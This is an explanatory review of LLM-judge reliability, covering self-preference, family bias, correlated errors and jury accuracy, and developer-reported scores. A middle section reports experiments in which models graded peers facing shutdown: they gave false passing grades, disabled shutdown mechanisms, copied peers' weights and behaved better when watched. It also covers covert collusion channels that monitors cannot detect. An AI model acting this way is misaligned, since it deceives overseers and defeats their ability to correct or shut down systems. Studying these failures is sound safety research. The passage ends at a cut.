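A judge that grades most models' answers accurately can still be unreliable for one particular model. If the judge comes from the same family as that model, it may fail to recognise the same requests as dangerous, and testing the judge on other models' answers would not reveal this.

### Self-preference, family preference and correlated errors

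Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models, for example when one Qwen model grades another. Two models have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

Suppose a model's answer wrongly states that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the same model, acting as a judge, later marks the answer correct. The cause is a shared mistake if the model would pass the same answer from any author, but self-preference if it would reject that answer from another model. Models from different companies can also share mistakes. A judge that favours another model on purpose is a separate problem.

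A judge may choose its own text because it recognises the text, because the text is familiar, or because the text is better. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models' preference for their own summaries was linked to their ability to recognise them. Wataoka and colleagues pointed to familiarity instead, because judges scored text that is easy for a model to predict higher than people did. Some early studies only counted how often a judge chose its own answers, so a judge that wrote the best answers would look biased.

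### Separating bias from quality

One solution is to have different judges assess the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote them. If the other seven judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is two positions. The average bias was 1.22 positions, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, even those whose answers were among the weakest. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 positions.

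This method removes the effect of differences in quality but not of shared mistakes. A model that is wrong about a drug dose will write the wrong dose and then rank that answer highly because the dose looks correct to it. Many such cases could have contributed to the 1.22 positions.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or passing a code test. They measured how often each of 12 judges wrongly passed outputs that failed a requirement. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models, although its verdicts were 97% accurate overall.

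GPT-5's mistakes might be harder to spot, but when the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands. The easiest band contained no cases from GPT-5. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than a five-judge majority did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Two Llama judges showed no such favouritism.

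The most sceptical study is *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), who suspected that judges often choose their own wrong answers because the questions are too hard for them. To test this, they had a judge choose between its own wrong answer and a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

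On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% chance of winning, but only 6.5 percentage points remained after comparison with how it graded other models' answers. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 30%, but the same comparison gave −6.5 points, meaning it was slightly harder on itself than on others. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining bias also appeared in stronger models. On AlpacaEval, it rose from 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 11.9 for Qwen2.5-32B.

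This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated self-preference, but it is less reassuring about test results. A judge that passes wrong answers because it finds the questions hard still inflates the score. The inflation is greatest when the judge and the graded model find the same questions hard, because the judge then misses errors on the questions the model most often gets wrong.

Another approach pairs answers of nearly equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 models this way and found that more capable ones were not reliably less biased. Having judges compare each aspect of an answer separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, the method relies on two more judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide which answers are equally good, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.66.

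### Preference for the same family

A judge's preference for its own model family is also easy to confuse with quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from every pair of families. No judge graded its own text. Measured by how much more a judge supported its own family than the others, Qwen had a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi had none. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so this measure mostly tracked quality.

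The researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same model family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other three judges. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favored their own family by 7.6 points. Across all four judges, this preference averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

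A 6.7-point advantage is large compared with the gaps on many leaderboards. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points, although the two measures are not directly comparable. A panel with one judge from the same model family as one of the two candidates also reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Each word or word piece was about twice as easy for judges to predict in text from their own family as in text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but predictable text may also be better in ways the researchers did not measure. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference remained even among the most predictable text for the judges. Recognition seemed to matter more in their coding test. When judges identified their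 own failed code as theirs, they were 1.88 times as likely to wrongly pass it as other models' failed code, compared with 0.72 times as likely when they did not.

Judges don't always favour models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was 2.78% harsher on Qwen models than other judges were.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

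Some leaderboards try to avoid self-preference by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour other models that behave like them. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

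Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would do so. Without correcting for $c_{\text{exp}}$, accurate models would look alike because they are usually right. Unlike some older measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability a model gives to each option rather than only its top choice.

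Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with ten options, and are fully confident in their answers. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 64.4% of questions. If they actually agree on 82%, their CAPA is about 0.49. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would from their accuracies alone, and 1 is the maximum.

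The team used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult problems in 14 subjects. Nine judges graded written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The models also took a multiple-choice version, which the team used to measure accuracy and similarity. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 51%.

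Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects merit, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. After accuracy was controlled for, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The control is imperfect because a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions may differ from its accuracy on questions that require written answers.

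The result can occur even when the judge does not recognise which model wrote an answer. A judge without the correct answer has to rely on its own judgement, so it will tend to pass answers that it would have given. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models from six families for pairs that failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions would predict, giving more weight to easy questions. When two models shared more mistakes on biology and psychology questions, one judging the other also tended to wrongly pass more of its answers on law and business questions (a rank correlation of 0.51). The same estimates predicted errors in grading maths, with a correlation of 0.44. Some of the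 pairs that failed together were from different companies, including pairs among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When the judge also wrote the training data

Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model later judges the new one, it may favour answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and reports that each judge clearly favoured the "student" models trained on its data. The bias was stronger for smaller students and on certain types of question, and was hardest to detect on subjective questions.

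A small company might train its model on 50,000 answers written by a GPT model, then use the same GPT model to compare its model with a competitor's. The company's model and the judge have different names and developers, so a rule against judging models from one's own family would not exclude the judge. A reader would need to know where the training data came from, which companies often do not disclose. Comparing the two models' answers with CAPA might still reveal their similarity, but not its cause.

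### Replacing the judge

If a developer changes judges between two versions of its model, a higher score might come from the new judge rather than the new model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested two common ways to upgrade a judge. For larger models, they used four Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and for newer releases, they used four successive versions of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They also included GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for comparison.

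The table shows how often the verdicts matched the reference labels on four sets of judgements.

| Test set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs designed to mislead judges) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (broad comparisons) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

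The larger Qwen3 judge was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM, and no judge was best on everything. The team made 18 comparisons on the three sets of paired answers, each between a model and the next one in its series. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a reliable difference in only two, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points.

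Better judges were more stable, but not completely. Reversing the order of the two answers on LLMBar changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. The newest MiniMax judge, M2.7, was at the top of that range. Adding meaningless padding misled the smallest Qwen3 judge 54.7% of the time and the MiniMax judges about 13% of the time.

The largest changes came from debate between two judges. When Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 points to 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the weaker judge may have added nothing. The software also counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not save the original text, so nobody can now tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

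### What a jury of judges adds

Evaluators often combine several judges' verdicts by majority vote. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

$$3(0.7)^2 - 2(0.7)^3 = 0.784.$$

The jury is therefore right 78.4% of the time. To allow for correlated errors, Yang, Hou and Yang assume that all judges have the same chance $q$ of being right on a given item, and that $q$ varies from item to item. It follows a beta distribution with average $p$, and the correlation $\rho$ determines how much it varies. With three judges, the majority is right with probability

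$$3E[q^2] - 2E[q^3],$$

where

$$E[q^2] = p^2 + \rho p(1-p), \qquad E[q^3] = E[q^2]\,\frac{ps+2}{s+2}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.9$, $E[q^2]$ is 0.679 and $E[q^3]$ is about 0.6683, so a jury of three is right 70.0% of the time. The two extra judges add almost nothing. Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit, since the jury is right 74.5% of the time at a correlation of 0.2 and 71.4% at 0.5.

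Correlation also makes unanimous verdicts less informative. Three independent judges would all agree on 37% of items and be wrong on about 7% of those. Three judges with a correlation of 0.9 would be wrong on 29% of the items they agree on, but they would look far more certain to someone who sees only the verdicts, because they would agree on 94% of items.

Yang, Hou and Yang formed juries by asking the same judge several times, with some randomness in its output. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors in a judge's repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The formula's predictions of jury accuracy were typically off by 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points if the votes were treated as independent. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

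### How much judges from different families help

Those correlations are for one model voting repeatedly, and evaluators can reasonably reply that a good jury uses different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested such a jury, with nine judges from seven model families. On three of the four test sets, the judges decided how two statements relate or which explanation fits best, and 100 people had labeled each item. On the fourth, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two answers.

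On the main set, MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. That is much lower than the correlations for repeated votes, though the tasks and methods differed. Kohli converts it into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

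| Test set | Nine-judge majority | Best single judge | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The correct answer in the first three sets is whatever most people chose, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for RewardBench, where the labels are fixed and the panel was still worth only 2.0 votes.

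Comparing juries with the best judge is slightly unfair to juries, because evaluators need reliable labels to know which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the majority vote did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. On MNLI, the errors of judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for judges from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, fewer than for the original panel of nine.

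Mixed panels are better at reducing self-preference. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a committee of judges from five model families lowered GPT-5's ratio on its own code from 20 to 4.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. But even on requirements that every model had failed, the five judges agreed more than chance would predict about which outputs to pass, which can only come from shared errors.

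A second judge can also review the first one's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that experts preferred a wrong answer. With this cue, the first judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 66.5% of the time. GPT-4o's review raised this to 82.8%, but Kimi-K2.5's lowered it to 50%, even though Kimi-K2.5 alone was right 82% of the time. When the cue was the user's own opinion, GPT-4o's review made no real difference, while GLM-5's raised accuracy from 65.5% to 89%. GLM-5 alone scored 88.5%, so replacing the first judge with GLM-5 would have worked about as well.

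Evaluators can give less weight to judges whose errors overlap with those of the graded model or the other judges. Kuai and colleagues tried this with three judges and raised accuracy from 84.7% under majority vote to 88.2%. Simply giving more weight to the more accurate judges achieved 88.1%.

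## Whether a grader might favour the graded model on purpose

Judges with different blind spots can sometimes correct each other's mistakes. This helps less if a judge recognises a wrong answer but passes it anyway because a fail would lead the developer to shut down the graded model.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss a judge that favours the graded model on purpose, because the judge's verdicts have no consequences during the test. The judge may also need to change very few verdicts. Suppose a developer withdraws any model that scores below 80% on 20 questions, and a model gets 15 right. The judge can keep the model in use by passing one wrong answer, which raises the score from 75% to 80%, and still grade the other 19 answers correctly.

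### What counts as collusion

A grader colludes with the model it grades if it meets all of these conditions:

- It knows or guesses what its verdict will cause.
- It prefers one outcome.
- Because of that preference, it gives a false verdict in the model's favour that it would not otherwise give.

Here, a grader "prefers" that a model stay in use if its verdicts consistently move in whichever direction keeps the model in use. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

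Research on AI agents usually defines collusion as something two or more agents do together. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as secret coordination that breaks the system designer's rules, either through messages or through shared incentives alone. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses an earlier definition, under which agents collude if they jointly benefit at a victim's expense. In grading, the victim is whoever relies on the score, such as the hospital group in the invented example. But a grader can help the graded model even if that model does nothing and doesn't know it is being helped.

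In agreed collusion, the two models first exchange something, such as a promise or a signal. People can't always detect this by reading the messages. According to *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026), a monitor that sees only the messages can't do better than chance against some hidden channels. If coded messages are statistically identical to ordinary ones, a monitor can't tell them apart from the text alone.

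Two models that reason alike can also collude without any exchange between them. Companies sometimes keep prices high by watching and matching each other's prices, which economists call tacit collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2020 simulation in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Those algorithms competed repeatedly, whereas a grader may never have interacted with the model it grades. But if the two had similar training, the grader may be able to predict what the other model would do in its place.

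Some cases are clearly self-preference rather than collusion. One example is a judge that gives high marks to text resembling its own because the prose is familiar, and would give the same marks if nobody used the scores.

It is harder to classify a judge that grades a model more leniently after reading that the developer will retire the model for a low score. The judge is colluding if the prospect of retirement changed its verdict. If any serious-sounding sentence in the prompt would have had the same effect, the judge is biased towards leniency but has no preference about what happens to the model.

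When two copies of one model grade each other, a wrong answer may pass because both copies make the same mistake. The grading copy colludes only if it would have failed that answer when nothing depended on the score. The copies can collude without an agreement, because each can predict the other's behaviour from its own.

### Models that grade a peer facing shutdown

Potter and colleagues tested whether models protect each other in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for ICML 2026. They placed a model in a fictional company, OpenBrain, and gave it a routine task involving a second AI agent, its "peer". Doing the task properly would lead to the peer's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer.

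Four of the six scenarios involved grading. In one, the model read a year of the peer's financial results and graded the peer from A to C. The results deserved a C, which meant shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 of the peer's answers, and company policy was to shut down any agent whose average fell below a threshold, such as 80%. The peer's true score was always below the threshold. The other two used the same scoring task to test whether the model would switch off the shutdown mechanism and whether it behaved differently when told that nobody was monitoring it.

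The model learned about the peer from a memory file describing 47 rounds of trust games, in which players gain by cooperating but can exploit each other. The file gave a cooperative peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. The team's later paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reproduces the prompts and files.

Some models inflate scores even when nothing is at stake, so in the two simpler grading scenarios the researchers subtracted the rate of inflation in a version that didn't mention shutdown. If a model raised the peer's score above the threshold in 40 of 100 runs with the shutdown policy and 10 of 100 without it, the measured effect would be 30 percentage points. This removes score inflation that doesn't depend on the consequence, including inflation from self-preference and shared mistakes.

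All eight models protected their peers in at least some scenarios. The models came from OpenAI (GPT 5.2), Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Pro), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5). Kahn of *Fortune* counted seven models in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), because the version released in the spring did not include Opus. Besides misreporting scores, models disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied a peer's weights (the file that makes up the model) to another server, and behaved better when they thought people were watching.

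The paper reports rates of up to 99%. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are the most striking figures, but neither measures how often a model would inflate a score. Models protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

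The best evidence that some of the false grades were deliberate comes from the models' written reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash weighed scoring accurately against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro made up technical reasons to mark wrong answers correct, and noted that this would bring the peer's score above the threshold. These cases appear to meet every condition in the definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process, which can obstruct a test but doesn't produce a false score.

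A blind spot should not depend on whether anyone is watching, so a difference between monitored and unmonitored runs is evidence against an honest mistake. However, the monitored version also included a warning that the company would retrain or replace evaluators that broke the rules. A model might therefore grade accurately to protect itself, rather than because people could see its work.

### Replications and objections

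*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent study on LessWrong, repeated the experiment on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. Most results went in the same direction as the originals. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original software and settings, they also got different results from before, possibly because Google had updated the model.

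The replication covered only behaviours for which the first paper had found a statistically significant effect. This was a sensible use of a small sample, but it could not reveal effects the first paper had missed.

Its most useful addition was a test that kept the same history of cooperation but replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. The four models in this test protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. With roughly 50 runs per condition, the test could easily have missed a difference of 10 points, but its results don't support the idea that models are especially loyal to other AI systems.

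A general reluctance to cause harm would explain this result better than loyalty would. That motive is less sinister, but a grader that inflates a score because shutdown seems cruel is still knowingly changing its verdict to get the outcome it prefers. The motive matters more for predicting where else the problem will appear, since a reluctance to cause harm could also affect models that assess employees, students or job applicants.

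Critics can also object that the scenarios hint at the expected behaviour. The system prompt told the model to read its memory, which described only its relationship with the peer. In the cooperative version, the file praised the peer for being fair and valuing a long-term relationship. None of this is relevant to marking maths answers, so a model might reasonably infer that the exercise was about the relationship. It might then act as a loyal colleague, as it would in a story.

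Google DeepMind research described by Kahn makes this objection more serious. It found that models in earlier experiments resisted their own shutdown largely because the prompts stressed the importance of the goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without that language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The prompts did instruct models to make a coherent plan and tell them that they didn't need permission to complete the task.

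In a later paper, the team controlled for several of these problems. They removed the instructions about planning and permission, used real company names, and replaced the trust games with ordinary conversations about topics such as weather and astronomy. They also tried peers from other model families and told models to grade objectively. These are good controls because each changes one suspect feature of the original set-up.

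A more realistic test used Gemini CLI and OpenCode, software that companies use to run AI agents, but it did not include grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro again copied a peer's weights, and in one run it changed the file's date so that the file would qualify for transfer. In 16 runs, agents discovered that the supposed weights were almost all zeros, though the researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

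This behaviour varies by model and set-up. In a separate experiment, reported in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Some overrode the decision, some refused on principle and some complied fully. Adding information about a peer to the scenario raised GPT-4o's rate of protecting itself from 1% to 43%.

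The results also vary with a model's size and settings. In the LessWrong replication, larger Qwen3.5 models generally protected peers less than smaller ones did. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to copy a peer's weights, but it made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less likely to do so.

All these experiments were staged, and none involved a grader whose verdicts really decided what happened to a model. The replication mentions a real incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took unauthorised actions to help each other. That incident shows agents helping peers outside a planned experiment, but it did not involve a grader falsifying a score.

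### Judges told what their verdicts would cause

Most LLM judges just read an answer and give a verdict, with no memory of the graded model and no tools for changing files. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stating the consequence could affect this simpler kind of grader.

They collected 1,520 answers based on HarmBench, MT-Bench and WildGuard, another safety benchmark. The answers were of four types: good, subtly harmful or flawed, openly harmful, and refusals. Three judges labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts. The baseline prompt contained nothing about consequences. Each of the other three gave one consequence: the developer would retrain low-scoring models, permanently remove low-scoring models, or release high-scoring models to millions of users.

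The largest consistent changes were for subtly harmful answers. The table shows how many of these answers each judge marked unsafe on HarmBench.

| Judge | No stated consequence | Retraining for low scores | Removal for low scores | Wide release for high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

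Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of wide release to make judges stricter. They found the opposite, which they call a paradox. The result is paradoxical only if the judges were trying to protect users. A judge that favoured the graded model on purpose would be more lenient in all three conditions, because a good score always leads to a better outcome for that model.

Other results fit that explanation poorly. Such a judge should respond more to permanent removal than to retraining, but across all the HarmBench answers, unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 2.0 points for removal and 3.2 for retraining. On MT-Bench, all three judges marked refusals unsafe more often after reading about the consequences, which would hurt the graded model.

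The overall effect is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across HarmBench and WildGuard, but its detailed results show average drops of about 2.7 points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard. It counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including those with no change. The detailed results show 46 decreases in unsafe verdicts, 16 increases and 10 ties.

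The experiment does not control for the effect of adding text to the prompt, whatever the text says. The baseline prompt was a single sentence calling the judge a helpful assistant. Each of the other prompts added a capitalised heading and two sentences about a safety programme, an audit or a release decision. An equally prominent note about something irrelevant might have shifted the verdicts by the same amount.

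Judges often react strongly to prompt changes that are unrelated to what happens to the graded model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that more detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 points on a question-answering task. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), false hints that an agent had done badly misled judges more often than false hints that it had done well, on four of five sets of tasks. Added text therefore doesn't always make judges lenient, although a hint about the right verdict differs from a statement about the verdict's consequences.

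Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's reasoning in 4,560 judgements for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But their search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which should sometimes appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. Finding no matches suggests the search may not have worked as intended.

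If the search worked, the result makes deliberate favouritism less likely in this experiment. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about raising its peer's score above the threshold, whereas these judges gave no sign of having a goal. However, a judge's explanation can leave out what influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels describing an answer's author changed verdicts, but the judges' explanations never mentioned the labels.

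### Telling collusion from bias

Researchers cannot tell from a grader's verdicts under normal conditions whether it is colluding. They have to keep the answer the same, change one fact about the situation and see whether the verdict changes. The table lists the results expected under different explanations.

| Explanation | A low score leads to shutdown | A high score leads to shutdown | A low score gets a human author fired |
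|---|---|---|---|
| The judge likes familiar prose | No change | No change | No change |
| Any talk of serious consequences makes it lenient | More lenient | More lenient | More lenient |
| It avoids causing harm | More lenient | Stricter | More lenient |
| It favours other AI models | More lenient | Stricter | Little or no change |

Only the last two explanations can amount to collusion. The most informative change would be to reverse the consequence, so that a pass harms the graded model, because a judge trying to protect the model would then have to fail good answers. Neither Potter's team nor Gupta and colleagues tried this. The prompts should also match in length and seriousness, and any pass mark should stay the same, since a judge's scores might drift towards a stated target regardless of what happens to models that miss it.

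Changing the stated author of an answer tests for loyalty more directly. In *The Silent Judge*, judges preferred answers labelled as human to the same answers labelled as written by a language model, whereas a judge loyal to AI would do the opposite. But the verdicts had no consequences for the stated authors, so a judge that protects other models only from shutdown could have given the same verdicts.

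When the judge and the graded model are copies of one model, researchers need to separate who wrote an answer from who the judge thinks wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) does this by having a model rate the same work with no stated author, labelled as its own, or labelled as the work of another AI or a person. The paper also varies whether the model really produced the work. If a judge's verdict changes with the label, a shared blind spot cannot be the only cause. Varying the consequences of the verdict along with the labels would show whether the judge protects its own copies in particular.

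A judge may also infer what its verdict is for without being told. A capable model that receives 1,000 answers to criminal requests could work out that a developer is running a safety test, and that a bad result might delay or prevent a release. Stating the consequence would then add no information, so an experiment that compares verdicts with and without the statement could find no effect even if the judge colluded in both cases. A better baseline would tell the judge that nobody will use the scores, but that works only if the judge believes it.

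## What readers take on trust when developers test their own models

The people testing a model often work for the company that made it, and they usually care what the results will lead to. They choose the judge, write its prompt and decide which results to publish. A reader who sees only the final number has to trust all of these choices.

### Choices behind a published score

| Choice | Example of an error | Effect on the result |
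|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint to test | Staff test a stronger version than customers can use | The model looks more skilled than it is |
| How hard to push the model | Staff give it too little time or poor tools | It looks less skilled, and a dangerous model looks safer |
| Which judge and prompt to use | The judge is lenient | Quality looks higher and harm looks rarer |
| Which runs to leave out | Staff keep only the best of several runs | The model looks better, whatever the test measures |
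| Where to set the pass mark | Staff allow too much of a dangerous ability | A dangerous model passes |
| When to set the pass mark | Staff set it after seeing the result | The model is more likely to pass |

In the invented example, the developer got four harmful-answer rates between 2% and 7% and published the lowest. The model would pass if staff then decided that anything under 3% was acceptable, but the same result would have stopped the release if they had set a limit of 1% beforehand.

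Some of these choices became visible when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, because the company kept changing its published scores. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On a hacking test, the score for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't use, and that it was looking into restoring the lower figure.

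The software around a model can matter even more. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark's creators measured 63% for Astra with their standard set-up and 99.9% with a more powerful one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports the 99.9% score. Both scores are accurate, but a customer with ordinary tools may get a score closer to 63%.

OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the checkpoint, software and run, and that its changes were meant to give the best estimate for the available model. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that Astra's system card (the technical report published with a model) didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. The change from 4.2% to 2% would be about four answers in a test of 200 questions, which could easily be chance, but 110 answers in a test of 5,000, which would need an explanation.

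A threshold can be as disputable as the score measured against it. Anthropic argued that its staff's productivity gains from AI would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making staff work about five times as fast would be enough. If the gain is fourfold, and both sides mean the same thing by productivity, Anthropic is far below its own threshold but close to Redwood's.

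### How much developers disclose

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each result came with a few basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls randomness. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, outsiders gave 16.6% of the settings on average and developers gave 0.0%.

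These figures may overstate the problem because much of the database they describe comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion. It could lack a setting that a developer explained in a long report. The records also contained no links to preregistrations, which are plans published before a test. Without such a plan, a reader can't easily tell whether the developer set the pass mark before or after getting the result.

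For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, usually someone other than the developer. The developer was the only source for about 15% of results on agent benchmarks and under 1% of those on safety benchmarks.

When different organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Across all pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%, so it depends heavily on which reports are treated as comparable. Neither figure shows that developers give themselves higher scores, because both include gaps in either direction. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance, which can easily produce larger gaps on a small benchmark.

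### Picking the best of many variants

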